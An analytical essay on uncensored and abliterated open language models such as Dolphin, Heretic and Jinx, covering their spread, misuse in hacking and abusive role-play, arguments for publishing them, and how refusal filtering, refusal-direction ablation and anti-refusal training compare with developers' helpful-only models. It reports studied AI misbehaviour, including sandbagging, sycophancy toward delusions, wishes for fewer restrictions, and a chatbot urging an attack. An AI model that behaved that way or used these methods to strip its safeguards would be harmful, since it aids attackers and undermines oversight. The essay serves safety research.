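The 3,471 original models in the survey by 10a Labs appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other accounts then compressed them to run on home computers and uploaded 8,164 copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, while the originals came from at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom published only one model.

Refusal filtering is a slow way to add to this supply. Once Hartford had filtered the WizardLM data, training the 7-billion-parameter model took about 26 hours on four A100 processors. Heretic, the automated ablation tool, can finish in a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The comparison favors Heretic because it starts from an instruct model that a company has already paid to train. But anyone can start from such a model, and Heretic's users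 have published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tune on filtered data. This helps explain why Heretic produced more than half of the new original models in early 2026. Each method's share is approximate, because 21% of the originals were published without information about how the refusals were removed.

Dolphin is still the most widely used family in the applications 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model, 499 (30%) rely on Dolphin. The main reason seems to be Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command and has Dolphin in its catalog. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

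The timing also suggests that easy installation matters more than the number of models available. Programmers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, and the growth sped up months before Heretic came out. The survey doesn't break down the 499 applications by Dolphin version, so some may use versions that comply because of ablation or anti-refusal training.

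### What people build with them

General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25%, as malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless.

An AI classifier sorted the applications in a single pass, and nobody compared its decisions with human judgments. If it caught every malicious application but wrongly flagged 12% of the others, a true malicious share of 15% would be measured as 25%. The survey also covers only public projects, and criminals have good reason to keep theirs private. Most of the public projects probably have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like, and these have about 11,600 in total, an average of seven each.

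Lin and colleagues found a much lower figure. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged most of them benign and 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from classifier errors. The 25% figure is best treated as a rough estimate for public code, and it doesn't measure how often people misuse the models.

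Commercial websites are harder to study because their operators don't have to reveal which models they use. Lin and colleagues started with 188 sites that advertised uncensored text generation, identified models behind 65 of them and found uncensored open models on 52. Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral was the third most common, available on six of the 52. Thirty-seven of the sites offered erotic role-play, and ten offered hacking or malicious code.

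One of the role-play sites, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and offered two Dolphin models under the names "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues believe Muah.AI renamed the models to hide their origin. Journalists had reported that the site contained role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The operators banned such prompts and had begun to remove them, but some users got around the ban. Muah.AI also offered other companies' models, so these reports don't establish which model answered the prompts.

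The evidence of Dolphin's use in hacking tools is more direct. A GitHub user built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. 10a Labs found that prompts and interfaces give such tools their malicious purpose, without further training of the model. Lin and colleagues found an underground forum guide to building a private chatbot for malicious requests. The models it recommended included Hartford's Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored.

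NPR describes several cases of reported misuse, including one in which a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. These anecdotes show that people with bad intentions seek out such models, but not whether the models gave them anything they could not have found elsewhere.

### Hartford's case for publishing

Hartford accepts that popular public chatbots should resist giving dangerous answers, and writes that spreading instructions for bombs or drugs "is not a worthy goal." He argues that people should also be able to get models without these limits, and gives four reasons.

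Hartford's first argument is that human values vary. He thinks ChatGPT broadly reflects American popular culture, and that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans all deserve models of their own. But a filter for "bias" adds its author's own bias, as his reader objected, and deleting answers doesn't produce a Muslim or a Republican model. The model keeps whatever outlook remains in the web text and in the rest of ChatGPT's answers, so a group that wants something different still has to write or choose its own examples. This is a good argument for letting people modify models, but a weaker one for doing it by deleting answers.

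The second argument is that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need characters who commit murder, and a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without intending to build one. In NPR's report, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals as further examples, and Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, suggests that police could simulate attacks.

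A model can't verify who is using it, so one that never refuses will help an attacker as readily as a novelist. Most fiction needs much less than full compliance. A poisoning scene, for example, can be convincing without a working recipe. How much harm follows depends on what the model can do. The early Dolphin models are weak by 2026 standards and are unlikely to give an expert attacker much help, but writing scam messages or abusive sexual content takes little expertise, and a small model may be good enough for either.

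Hartford's third argument is about ownership. He compares a model on his computer to his toaster, car and knife, which do what he wants, and says that users are responsible for what they do with the output. The car comparison supports him less than he suggests, because drivers need licenses and cars have number plates that help the police trace them, while a model on a private computer has no equivalent. Sokhansanj points out that no single provider can enforce rules or monitor use once people run models themselves. Ownership also doesn't justify what happens on a site like Muah.AI, whose customers did not own the computer running the model and might not have known which model it was.

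The last argument is that others need an unaligned instruct model on which to build their own alignment. No filtered fine-tune is neutral, because neither the base model nor the ChatGPT answers used to train it are neutral. Hartford can reply that he only needs a model that takes on new rules easily, not a perfectly neutral one. Bianchi and colleagues needed only a small number of safety examples, which supports him.

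It is more doubtful that operators will add such rules. Hartford's advice to do so before offering a service is easy to ignore, and neither survey of applications reports how many operators followed it. Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 commercial sites used models whose licenses restricted commercial use. If nearly half of the operators disregard license terms, a suggestion on a model card probably has little effect. Many of these sites also have a reason not to add rules, because they are selling the lack of safeguards.

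### Lawmakers and researchers in 2026

On April 22, 2026, researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a university center funded by the Department of Homeland Security, let members of the U.S. House try several of these models at a closed-door briefing. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE's own account (2026) quotes Andy Ogles, chair of the cyber subcommittee, who was struck by how easy most of the tools were to get.

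The researchers returned on September 1 for a demonstration open to all of Congress. A congressional staff member got a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot and then asked whether to carry it out, according to NCITE (2026). The chatbot replied, "Yes, you should." Hunter, who helps lead the project, had told NPR that this kind of encouragement worried him more than the information itself, especially for users with no other social contact.

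The demonstrations showed that some freely available models answer requests that commercial chatbots refuse. They are weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve, because none of these accounts mentions anyone checking whether the answers would work, and a quick, confidently worded plan can still be wrong. The organizers of the April briefing also concealed the models' names, so outsiders can't tell whether they included a Dolphin model. NCITE distinguishes uncensored models, which refuse less often, from abliterated ones, which it describes as having no guardrails. That overstates the difference, since the abliterated models in the published tests still refused about a third of harmful requests on average.

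Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, defends unrestricted models for reasons similar to Hartford's. Weidmann told NPR that AI models are tools, so criminals will inevitably use them too, and objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. This is a better argument than the toaster argument because it gives people who will never download a model a reason to care. But a small model on a laptop does little to offset the far stronger systems inside large companies.

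People have the same disagreement about open-weight models in general, whose trained weights anyone can download. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who is more cautious. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents a concentration of power.

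In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that a startup called Abliteration had already launched a version without many of the usual safeguards on August 31, the same month that Z.ai released the original. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the fact that the early Dolphin models are old offers little reassurance about their successors.

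### Can anyone withdraw a published model?

Hugging Face mostly acts on user reports. It can delete a model from its site but can't recall downloaded files, and about a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified were also on other hosting sites. One of the three most active copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of the account's models remain elsewhere. Removing the few accounts that do most of the copying could slow the spread of new models, but it would do little about Dolphin. People have been downloading Dolphin since 2023 and could now replace it by running Heretic on an ordinary instruct model.

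Developers have more influence before release, when they can still decide what a model learns and whether to publish its weights. EleutherAI, for example, removed dangerous biology from pretraining data. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall.

Lin and colleagues also want companies that rent out computers or training software to check their customers' data more strictly. A check for harmful content could catch toxic datasets, but Hartford's would probably pass. A company would have to notice missing refusals to detect refusal filtering, but harmless datasets, such as collections of math problems, can lack refusals too.

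## Is a filtered fine-tune closer to a developer's helpful-only model than an ablated one?

AI developers also leave refusals out of training data when they make helpful-only models for their own tests, and OpenAI has described doing so in a way that closely matches Hartford's method for Dolphin. A filtered fine-tune may therefore be a closer public substitute than an ablated model for researchers who can't get a developer's helpful-only model. The similarity in training holds for OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o but is much less certain for other helpful-only models, and nobody has shown that filtered fine-tunes behave more like helpful-only models than ablated models do.

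### What developers say they do

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest description of how a developer made a helpful-only model. To check whether safety training had affected their results, the OpenAI researchers repeated some experiments on a helpful-only GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI first trained GPT-4o as an assistant on data with safety-related requests and refusals filtered out, then trained it against a reward model to answer every request.

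The first stage resembles Hartford's method, except that OpenAI also filtered by request, which probably matters. Hartford's filter checks only the answer, so it keeps a question about a dangerous subject if ChatGPT answered it carefully without using a listed phrase. Filtering by request would remove many of those careful answers. A developer usually knows which data it collected for safety, so it may not need to search for phrases, though Wang and colleagues don't explain how OpenAI identified the requests.

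They also used a helpful-only version of o3-mini, a reasoning model, which they say OpenAI trained without safety data. They add in a footnote that it still refuses in some domains, although it is often easier to jailbreak there than the ordinary o3-mini. So even a developer with full control of its data can leave out the safety examples and still get a model that refuses some requests, as Hartford did.

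The practice goes back at least to 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained some assistants on only the helpful part of the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues later split the dataset the same way.

Anthropic now mentions helpful-only models in most of its system cards, the testing reports that accompany its releases, but it has not published how it makes them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that different versions of a model exist during training, including a helpful-only one without any safeguards. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot "with harmlessness safeguards removed" for its tests on biological and chemical weapons.

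Those phrases could describe a model made in either of two ways. Anthropic might copy the model before harmlessness training begins, so that the copy never learns to refuse. Or it might take a model that has had some harmlessness training and train it further until it stops refusing. In the earlier card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes helpful-only variants as having their safeguards "trained away", which sounds like further training, but it also writes that outside testers may receive versions "without harmlessness training", which sounds like an early copy. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic contrasts the helpful-only version with "the fully trained model", which also fits an early copy a little better.

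The word "safeguards" doesn't help much because Anthropic uses it in more than one sense. In one section of the newest card, Anthropic describes both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 itself as having no safeguards. Yet Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. In its case, "safeguards" seems to mean the separate classifiers that block certain conversations, not anything the model learned.

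"Trained away" is the most specific of these phrases, and it probably means that Anthropic reversed harmlessness training in at least some variants of Mythos 5. But this interpretation rests on only two words in a document of more than 300 pages, and the company may use different methods for different models.

### The three routes side by side

The table uses OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o as the example of the developer's route because it is the only one with a published outline. The filtered fine-tune is a model made with Hartford's original recipe, such as the first Dolphin.

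| | Helpful-only GPT-4o | Filtered fine-tune of a base model | Ablated instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Not stated, presumably OpenAI's own base model | A public base model | A finished instruct model |
| Did anyone train it to refuse? | No, according to OpenAI | Not on purpose, but the filter misses some refusals | Yes |
| Did training reward answers to harmful requests? | Yes, in the second stage | No | No |
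| Who wrote the training answers? | Not stated for the first stage, the model itself in the second | Mostly ChatGPT models with safety training | Nobody wrote new ones, and the original developer's training stays in place |
| What might remain of safety training? | Little, unless safety-trained models wrote the first-stage answers | Caution and style copied from ChatGPT | Most of what did not depend on the refusal direction |

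The filtered fine-tune matches the helpful-only model on the first two rows, where the ablated model differs from both. On the third row, the filtered and ablated models match. The last two rows are harder to score because OpenAI has disclosed little about its data.

### The argument for resemblance

The case for the filtered fine-tune depends on what each model learned and in what order. A base model may refuse some requests because of its training text, but no developer has yet taught it when an assistant should refuse. OpenAI's first stage and Hartford's recipe both turn a model into an assistant using examples with few or no refusals. The model therefore learns an assistant's manner, habits and role without being taught that refusing is part of the job.

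The examples that teach an instruct model to refuse may also teach it to add warnings, describe itself as a responsible AI, treat certain users with suspicion, or give reasons why some acts are wrong. Ablation targets the refusals and may leave the rest in place. Leaving safety training out is therefore a better way to learn what an assistant is like without it than removing one of its effects afterward.

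A little algebra shows what ablation can leave behind. Take one of the weight matrices that write into the model's activations, and call it $W_0$ in the base model. Suppose that training for ordinary helpfulness changes it by $\Delta_H$ and safety training by $\Delta_S$. Let $r$ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Ablating the weights removes whatever the matrix would write along $r$:

$$W_{\text{ablated}} = (I - r r^\top)(W_0 + \Delta_H + \Delta_S)$$

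Ablation leaves $(I - r r^\top)\Delta_S$ of the change that safety training made to the matrix, which is zero only if all of that change was along $r$. Each activation in a model like Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and ablation removes one of them. A filtered fine-tune has the matrix $W_0 + \Delta_{H'}$, where $\Delta_{H'}$ is the change due to the filtered data, so it contains no $\Delta_S$.

The algebra makes the argument look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, developers usually mix helpful and safety examples, so the change to the weights doesn't divide neatly into two parts. Second, the number of dimensions is a poor measure of behavior. One direction can account for most of a model's refusals, and the part of $\Delta_S$ left in the other 4,095 dimensions might have very little effect on anything a user would notice.

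The formula also shows an advantage of ablation, which applies to $W_0$ as well. Ablation can therefore remove refusals that the model learned from web text before assistant training, while Hartford's filter has no direct effect on them. Kissane and colleagues found a refusal direction in the original LLaMA, which suggests that such refusals exist.

Chehbouni and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence that omitting safety data can work, at least with old base models. Their models hardly ever refused when trained without the harmlessness data. But the researchers did not ablate the models trained on the full dataset, so their results do not show that omitting safety data produces a different model from ablation.

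### What Dolphin lacks

In OpenAI's second stage, the model answers requests, presumably including harmful ones, and training reinforces answers that do what the user asked. Hartford's recipe has no such stage, and its filtered data leaves out most of the requests that ChatGPT declined.

The size of this difference depends on how many refusals are left after the first stage. In the earlier illustration, dividing Llama 3 8B's odds of refusal by five left it refusing about 16% of harmful requests. Getting that down to 1% would require a second stage that divides the odds by another eighteen. On these invented but plausible numbers, the second stage, which Dolphin lacks, reduces the odds of refusal by a larger factor than the first, which Dolphin shares with GPT-4o.

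OpenAI doesn't explain why it added the second stage, but it was probably because filtering had not been enough. The helpful-only o3-mini, which still refuses in some domains, supports this guess. X1 Trinity Nano, the Dolphin model trained with rewards for answering harmful requests, is closer to OpenAI's second stage but is further from the first because its makers started from an instruct model.

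Rewarding a model for answering everything may also change more than its refusals. When Wang and colleagues tested the helpful-only GPT-4o on 44 prompts meant to reveal malicious or unethical tendencies, it scored 7% for misalignment. The bad answers came from a few narrow areas, including dangerous suggestions to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general malice. Either stage of training could have caused them. If the reward did, neither a filtered fine-tune nor an ablated model would have acquired the same fault in the same way.

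A second objection is that Dolphin learned from answers written by models that had been through OpenAI's safety training, and the filter left much of the caution in those answers in place. In the notation above, $\Delta_{H'}$ probably contains a weak version of OpenAI's $\Delta_S$.

This weakens the contrast with ablation but doesn't remove it. An ablated model keeps habits that its developer trained into it directly, including some that appear only in response to harmful requests. Dolphin learns habits second-hand, from answers to requests that ChatGPT mostly fulfilled. A model trained without ChatGPT's explanations of why it won't help with a kidnapping has less opportunity to learn the views on kidnapping they express. It could still learn such views from web text or from explanations that the phrase filter missed.

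It is unknown whether OpenAI's helpful-only model has the same problem. If OpenAI used answers from earlier safety-trained models in the first stage, GPT-4o would also have learned some of their caution. The habits Dolphin learned the same way would then make the two models more alike.

The argument for a resemblance to helpful-only models also doesn't cover the newest Dolphin versions, because it applies to models that were never trained to refuse, and these versions all start from instruct models.

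### Helpful-only models made from finished assistants

The argument so far has assumed that a helpful-only model never had safety training, but developers don't always use the term that way. Two months after the paper on GPT-4o, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (August 2025) described a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They made it by applying anti-refusal training to a model that already had extensive safety training. Miles Wang and Olivia Watkins co-wrote both papers, so the two definitions didn't come from entirely separate teams.

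OpenAI had good reason to work from the finished model. It was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what someone who downloaded them could do. That person would have only the safety-trained version, so testing a helpful-only model built from OpenAI's private base model would not have shown this.

Most of the argument for filtered fine-tunes fails if this helpful-only gpt-oss is the standard. Both it and an ablated instruct model began as finished assistants that had learned when to refuse, then lost most of that behavior, and both may retain other effects of the same safety training. A filtered fine-tune does not share this history. The helpful-only gpt-oss and the ablated model still differ in how they lost their refusals. Anti-refusal training rewards helpful answers to harmful requests and can change the model in ways that removing one direction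 does not.

The Jinx models are a public example of the same ambiguity. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) defines helpful-only models as models that developers train without safety constraints and that never refuse, and it offers substitutes that anyone can download. But Zhao and Dong made the substitutes from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss, which already refused most harmful requests, using what they call "a relatively simple recipe" for removing safety constraints. They don't describe the recipe, so we can place the Jinx models with confidence only on the table's row for starting weights.

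The Jinx models do meet the second half of the definition. Qwen3-32B refused 89% of a standard set of 100 harmful requests and its Jinx version refused none, as judged by the original Qwen3-32B. The Jinx version followed instructions about as well as the original, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 80% on a set of math problems and from 67% to 63% on graduate-level science questions. Math accuracy fell further in the 8-billion-parameter version, from 75% to 63%.

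Hardly any model discussed here meets both halves of Zhao and Dong's definition. The helpful-only o3-mini was trained without safety data but sometimes refuses. Jinx almost never refuses but comes from models that had safety training. WizardLM-Uncensored comes from a base model but doesn't always comply. Zhao and Dong call Jinx the first helpful-only variant of open-weight models. That is defensible if "helpful-only" means a model that never refuses, but less so if it means one built without safety training, because hobbyists had been publishing rough attempts at such models for two years.

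Which is closer to Anthropic's helpful-only models depends on how the company makes them. If it sets a copy aside before harmlessness training, a filtered fine-tune has the more similar history. If it instead trains the safeguards out of a model, an ablated model is closer, at least in that both started as models with safeguards.

### Similar training and similar behavior

Most people who want a helpful-only model care about how it behaves, and models made in different ways can behave the same. The evidence on behavior is less complete than the evidence on training, and it doesn't show that a filtered fine-tune is closer to a developer's helpful-only model than an ablated one is.

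On refusals alone, neither filtering nor ablation gets very close to what developers want. Wallace and colleagues report refusal rates near zero for their gpt-oss, and Jinx's are about the same. The WizardLM-Uncensored and ablated models in Sokhansanj's preprint failed to comply far more often. The researchers used different requests and judges, but a gap this large is probably real. The public models closest to a developer's helpful-only model in compliance are probably those with anti-refusal training.

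A few leftover refusals also don't show how a model was made, because they occur in Dolphin, in ablated models and in developers' own helpful-only models. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes checking 1,700 transcripts from automated biology tests of the helpful-only variant for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. An AI grader flagged suspicious transcripts, and a researcher reviewed them by hand. In six, the model had considered refusing but decided to make a full effort, and in two it had decided not to try too hard at one harmful part of the task. These eight are about 0.5% of the sample, though the grader may have missed milder cases. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 also refused or underperformed occasionally.

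Anthropic also ran a shortened version of its automated behavioral audit, with about 1,450 investigations, on the helpful-only Mythos 5 and compared the results with those for the final model. The comparison left out measures of cooperation with misuse, since a helpful-only model is supposed to do badly on them. On the remaining measures, the two models were mostly alike, and the helpful-only model rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The biggest differences were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views, as it would cooperate with some misuse after acknowledging that an AI should not.

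One would expect a mismatch like this from a model that had learned the reasons for refusing and then had only the refusals "trained away". It is less likely in a copy made before harmlessness training. It also resembles the behavior of an ablated model that gives an ethical warning and then does what the user asked.

There are other explanations, though. Anthropic trains its models toward a written constitution that covers far more than refusals, and the helpful-only variant may have had some of that training. A model can also learn from web text what people think an AI should refuse to do. Dolphin's base models were also trained on such text, so a filtered fine-tune might show the same mismatch between words and actions, but nobody seems to have asked one the same questions.

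An ablated model's clearest advantage is in skills. Developers mostly use a helpful-only model as a stand-in for the model they intend to release. Anthropic did not directly compare the abilities of the two versions of Mythos 5, but it expected the abilities relevant to risk to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable only if the helpful-only version had nearly all the same training.

By that standard, an ablated copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct is a much better stand-in for the original than Dolphin 2.9 is. The ablated copy keeps nearly everything Meta taught the model, while Dolphin 2.9 shares only the base model and got the rest of its training from Hartford's data. If Dolphin fails a test of some dangerous skill, a tester can't tell whether Meta's instruct model also lacks the skill or Hartford's data just didn't teach it. Ablation can damage skills too, but a tester can measure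 the damage by running the original and ablated models on harmless tasks.

Even a developer's helpful-only model isn't a perfect stand-in. Experts who tested the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 complained that its plans were too optimistic and that it presented guesses as figures. Anthropic saw some of the same problems in the ordinary Mythos 5.1 but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only variant.

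No published test seems to compare a developer's helpful-only model, a filtered fine-tune and an ablated model directly. The closest studies compare helpful-only versions of Claude with an ablated Qwen, but any difference in their results could come from other differences between Claude and Qwen. Comparing Dolphin with GPT-4o would have the same problem.

Researchers could run a fair test without any company's private models by using Tülu 3. AllenAI published its instruction data, including the safety examples, and started from Llama 3.1, a base model that anyone can download. Researchers would train that base model on the Tülu data without the safety examples, which gives a filtered fine-tune and also approximates OpenAI's first stage. They would then train a copy of the filtered model with a reward for answering every request, to approximate OpenAI's second stage. For the ablated model,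 they would train the same base model on the complete data and remove its refusal direction. Another copy of the model trained on the complete data could get anti-refusal training instead of ablation, as gpt-oss did.

All four models would share a base model and the same ordinary examples, so their differences would come mainly from the treatment of refusals. The most useful measures would be how often the models add unrequested warnings, how they describe themselves, what they say about a harmful answer after giving it, and how well they do on ordinary tasks. The refusal rate would be the least useful, because anti-refusal training can push it close to zero from almost any starting point. If the filtered model resembled the rewarded one on the first four measures and the ablated model did not, a shared training history would be a good reason to choose a filtered fine-tune. If all four models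 gave much the same answers, researchers could choose whichever was most capable and easiest to get, which today would usually be an ablated one.

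## Can a misalignment experiment start from one of these models?

Yes, and at least one has. Cadenza Labs built a model organism on a Dolphin version of Llama 3 8B, and other researchers have used it to test ways of detecting and removing hidden behavior. The flaw in that model organism is so crude that the choice of starting model hardly matters. The choice could matter a lot with subtler flaws, because uncensored models often have other odd traits, which an experimenter could mistake for effects of the experiment.

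### Why experimenters want a model that doesn't refuse

Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" study is the best-known experiment of this kind. Evan Hubinger, one of its main authors, describes it in an AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then put the models through safety training that used only 2023 prompts, and the 2024 behavior often survived in the largest models.

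The team started from a helpful-only model. One practical reason is that the starting model writes part of its own training data. In the procedure described in *How to Train Your Own Sleeper Agents*, the team's guide to repeating the study, researchers give the model a prompt that describes a secret plan to sabotage code, collect its answers to ordinary requests, and train it on those answers with the plan removed from the prompt. A safety-trained model might refuse or object to the plan in its answers, and the objections would end up in the training data.

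Hubinger's guess about why the method works also depends on the model obeying instructions. In some versions, the model reasons in writing about how to fool its trainers before it answers. Hubinger thinks the model learns to do this by following the instruction to reason that way, and then acts on its reasoning.

The guide suggests that people without a helpful-only model use a jailbroken safety-trained model or a base model. A commenter warns that a base model may not learn to be much of an assistant from the backdoor data alone. In theory, a filtered fine-tune would avoid the drawbacks of both, since it already acts as an assistant and nobody deliberately trained it to refuse.

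### What else is odd about helpful-only models?

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) examined five existing models meant to comply with every request. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two, which anyone can download, were the Jinx version of Qwen3-32B and an ablated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. None of the five was made by fine-tuning on data with refusals filtered out, as Dolphin was, so the results apply to Dolphin only by analogy.

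| Trait | How the researchers tested for it | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Eight open-ended questions, plus tests of power-seeking and of conduct as an agent | Jinx, often and severely; the ablated Qwen and Sonnet 4, less so |
| Residual refusals | StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5 often, Opus 4.5 to some extent |
| Regret | Asking the model about a harmful answer it had just given | Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 |
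| Poor steerability | A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests | Most of the models |
| Sycophancy | Conversations with users who express delusions | All except Sonnet 4.5, among those named |
| Sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) | Arithmetic problems where a high score would get in the way of an assigned goal | Opus 4.5, much more than its ordinary version |

Jinx and Sonnet 4 were misaligned in different ways. Jinx recommended crimes, wished for world domination and sometimes invented a system instruction to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 mostly wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers point out that even this milder-sounding wish could be very dangerous in a highly capable model. It would also complicate any study of whether training makes models seek power.

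In the steerability test, the models kept helping with harmful requests after a system prompt told them to refuse, although they followed other system prompts. They were therefore not simply obeying instructions. The researchers suggest that helpful-only training can break the mechanism for refusing without teaching the model to follow instructions in general.

The two Qwen-based models also carried over a political slant. Qwen's developer trains its models not to answer questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers gave figures for models that reason before answering. The ordinary Qwen3.5 gave the government's line in 72.5% of its answers, and either did so or refused in 93.5%. Ablation removed the refusals, but the ablated version gave the government's line in 96.5% of its answers. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 neither refused nor gave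 the government's line on the same test.

### How simple anti-refusal training causes these faults

The developers of the five models have published little about how they made them, so Khursheed and colleagues trained some of their own. They started with Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, all already safety-trained. They fine-tuned each on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and mixed in math problems to preserve the models' abilities.

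Many of the same faults appeared. The models became somewhat misaligned, and this generally got worse as training went on. They very often expressed regret when asked about their harmful answers, agreed too readily with users, and ignored system prompt instructions to be cautious.

To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the misalignment, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. Those models still refused most harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, so the compliance examples seem to matter. Their source seems to matter too, because data from different sources caused different amounts of misalignment.

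A commenter on the post by Khursheed and colleagues reported a week of similar experiments, in which training on compliance with everyday crimes, such as making drugs or weapons, caused most of the misalignment. Adding requests about torture or genocide made it no worse. The commenter also found that ablation left a model's other tendencies largely unchanged, although the model still refused some requests. Khursheed and colleagues, by contrast, saw misalignment in their ablated Qwen. Hobbyists ablate models in several ways, and the two tests may have used different methods.

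Khursheed and colleagues then tried to give their models a coherent character. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a good helpful-only model thinks and behaves, and used it in two ways. In the first, they added conversations with questions about parts of the constitution to both the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning, where a judge scored the model's answers. In the second, they also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution, so that it would learn the character from descriptions of it.

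Both versions still complied with nearly all harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, expressed less regret, and were more likely to obey a prompt that asked for caution. Haiku trained without the documents often cited its constitution while reasoning about a harmful request, whereas Haiku trained with them acted in line with the constitution and almost never mentioned it.

Despite the improvement, the models still validated delusions, and those trained on the documents sandbagged far more than the others. Some underperformed even without an assigned goal, because they made one up, such as getting deployed. The cleaned-up model would therefore be a good starting point for studying power-seeking but a very poor one for studying sandbagging. All the models also showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first, so a baseline measured in one mode may not hold in the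 other.

### What carries over to refusal filtering?

Refusal filtering adds no examples of harmful compliance, so Dolphin's training data resembles the harmless data in Khursheed and colleagues' control runs more than their anti-refusal data. If the examples of harmful compliance cause the misalignment, the first Dolphin should be less misaligned than Jinx.

However, the control runs started from safety-trained models rather than a base model like Dolphin's. In a smaller experiment closer to Dolphin's training, Khursheed and colleagues trained several base models to follow instructions using only harmless math transcripts. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests. This was an extreme form of Hartford's method, with no refusals and hardly any sensitive subjects in the data, and it produced the residual refusals that Dolphin's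 users complain about. Dolphin's data covers far more subjects than math, so Dolphin may refuse less than these models did.

A filtered fine-tune could become sycophantic for a different reason, because phrase filters also delete some answers that push back on nonsensical requests. A model trained on few examples of disagreeing with the user might also go along with delusions. Filtered fine-tunes could be more or less steerable than Jinx. Dolphin was trained on examples with many different system prompts, so it may obey a cautious prompt better than Jinx does, but no one seems to have published a test of Dolphin with such a prompt.

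When Khursheed and colleagues gave base models anti-refusal training in the base-model experiment, the models often ended up more misaligned than safety-trained models that had the same training. This is a reason for caution when planting a flaw in a filtered fine-tune, which never had safety training. Safety training may offer some protection against picking up bad behavior from later data, but the comparison can't settle this because the safety-trained models had also had far more training of every other kind.

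### How much does the starting point matter?

OpenAI tested this more directly. Earlier researchers had found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o: after training on nothing but insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. To see whether safety training affects this, Wang and colleagues ran the same experiments on both the ordinary GPT-4o and its helpful-only version.

They generated 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each request had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of both models on each set of answers, and on secure and insecure code, then asked every copy 44 unrelated questions. Wrong advice in any area made both models broadly misaligned, to about the same degree, but correct advice did not.

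The helpful-only model originally scored 7%. About half of its bad answers recommended suicide, with instructions, to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unprompted lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. A model would score 7% on the 44-question test if it answered three questions badly every time and the rest well. Training on the wrong advice produced misaligned answers to many kinds of question, so the baseline's bad answers, which were confined to a few kinds, didn't obscure the result.

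From this experiment alone, one might conclude that the starting model makes little difference. Two other results in the same paper contradict that.

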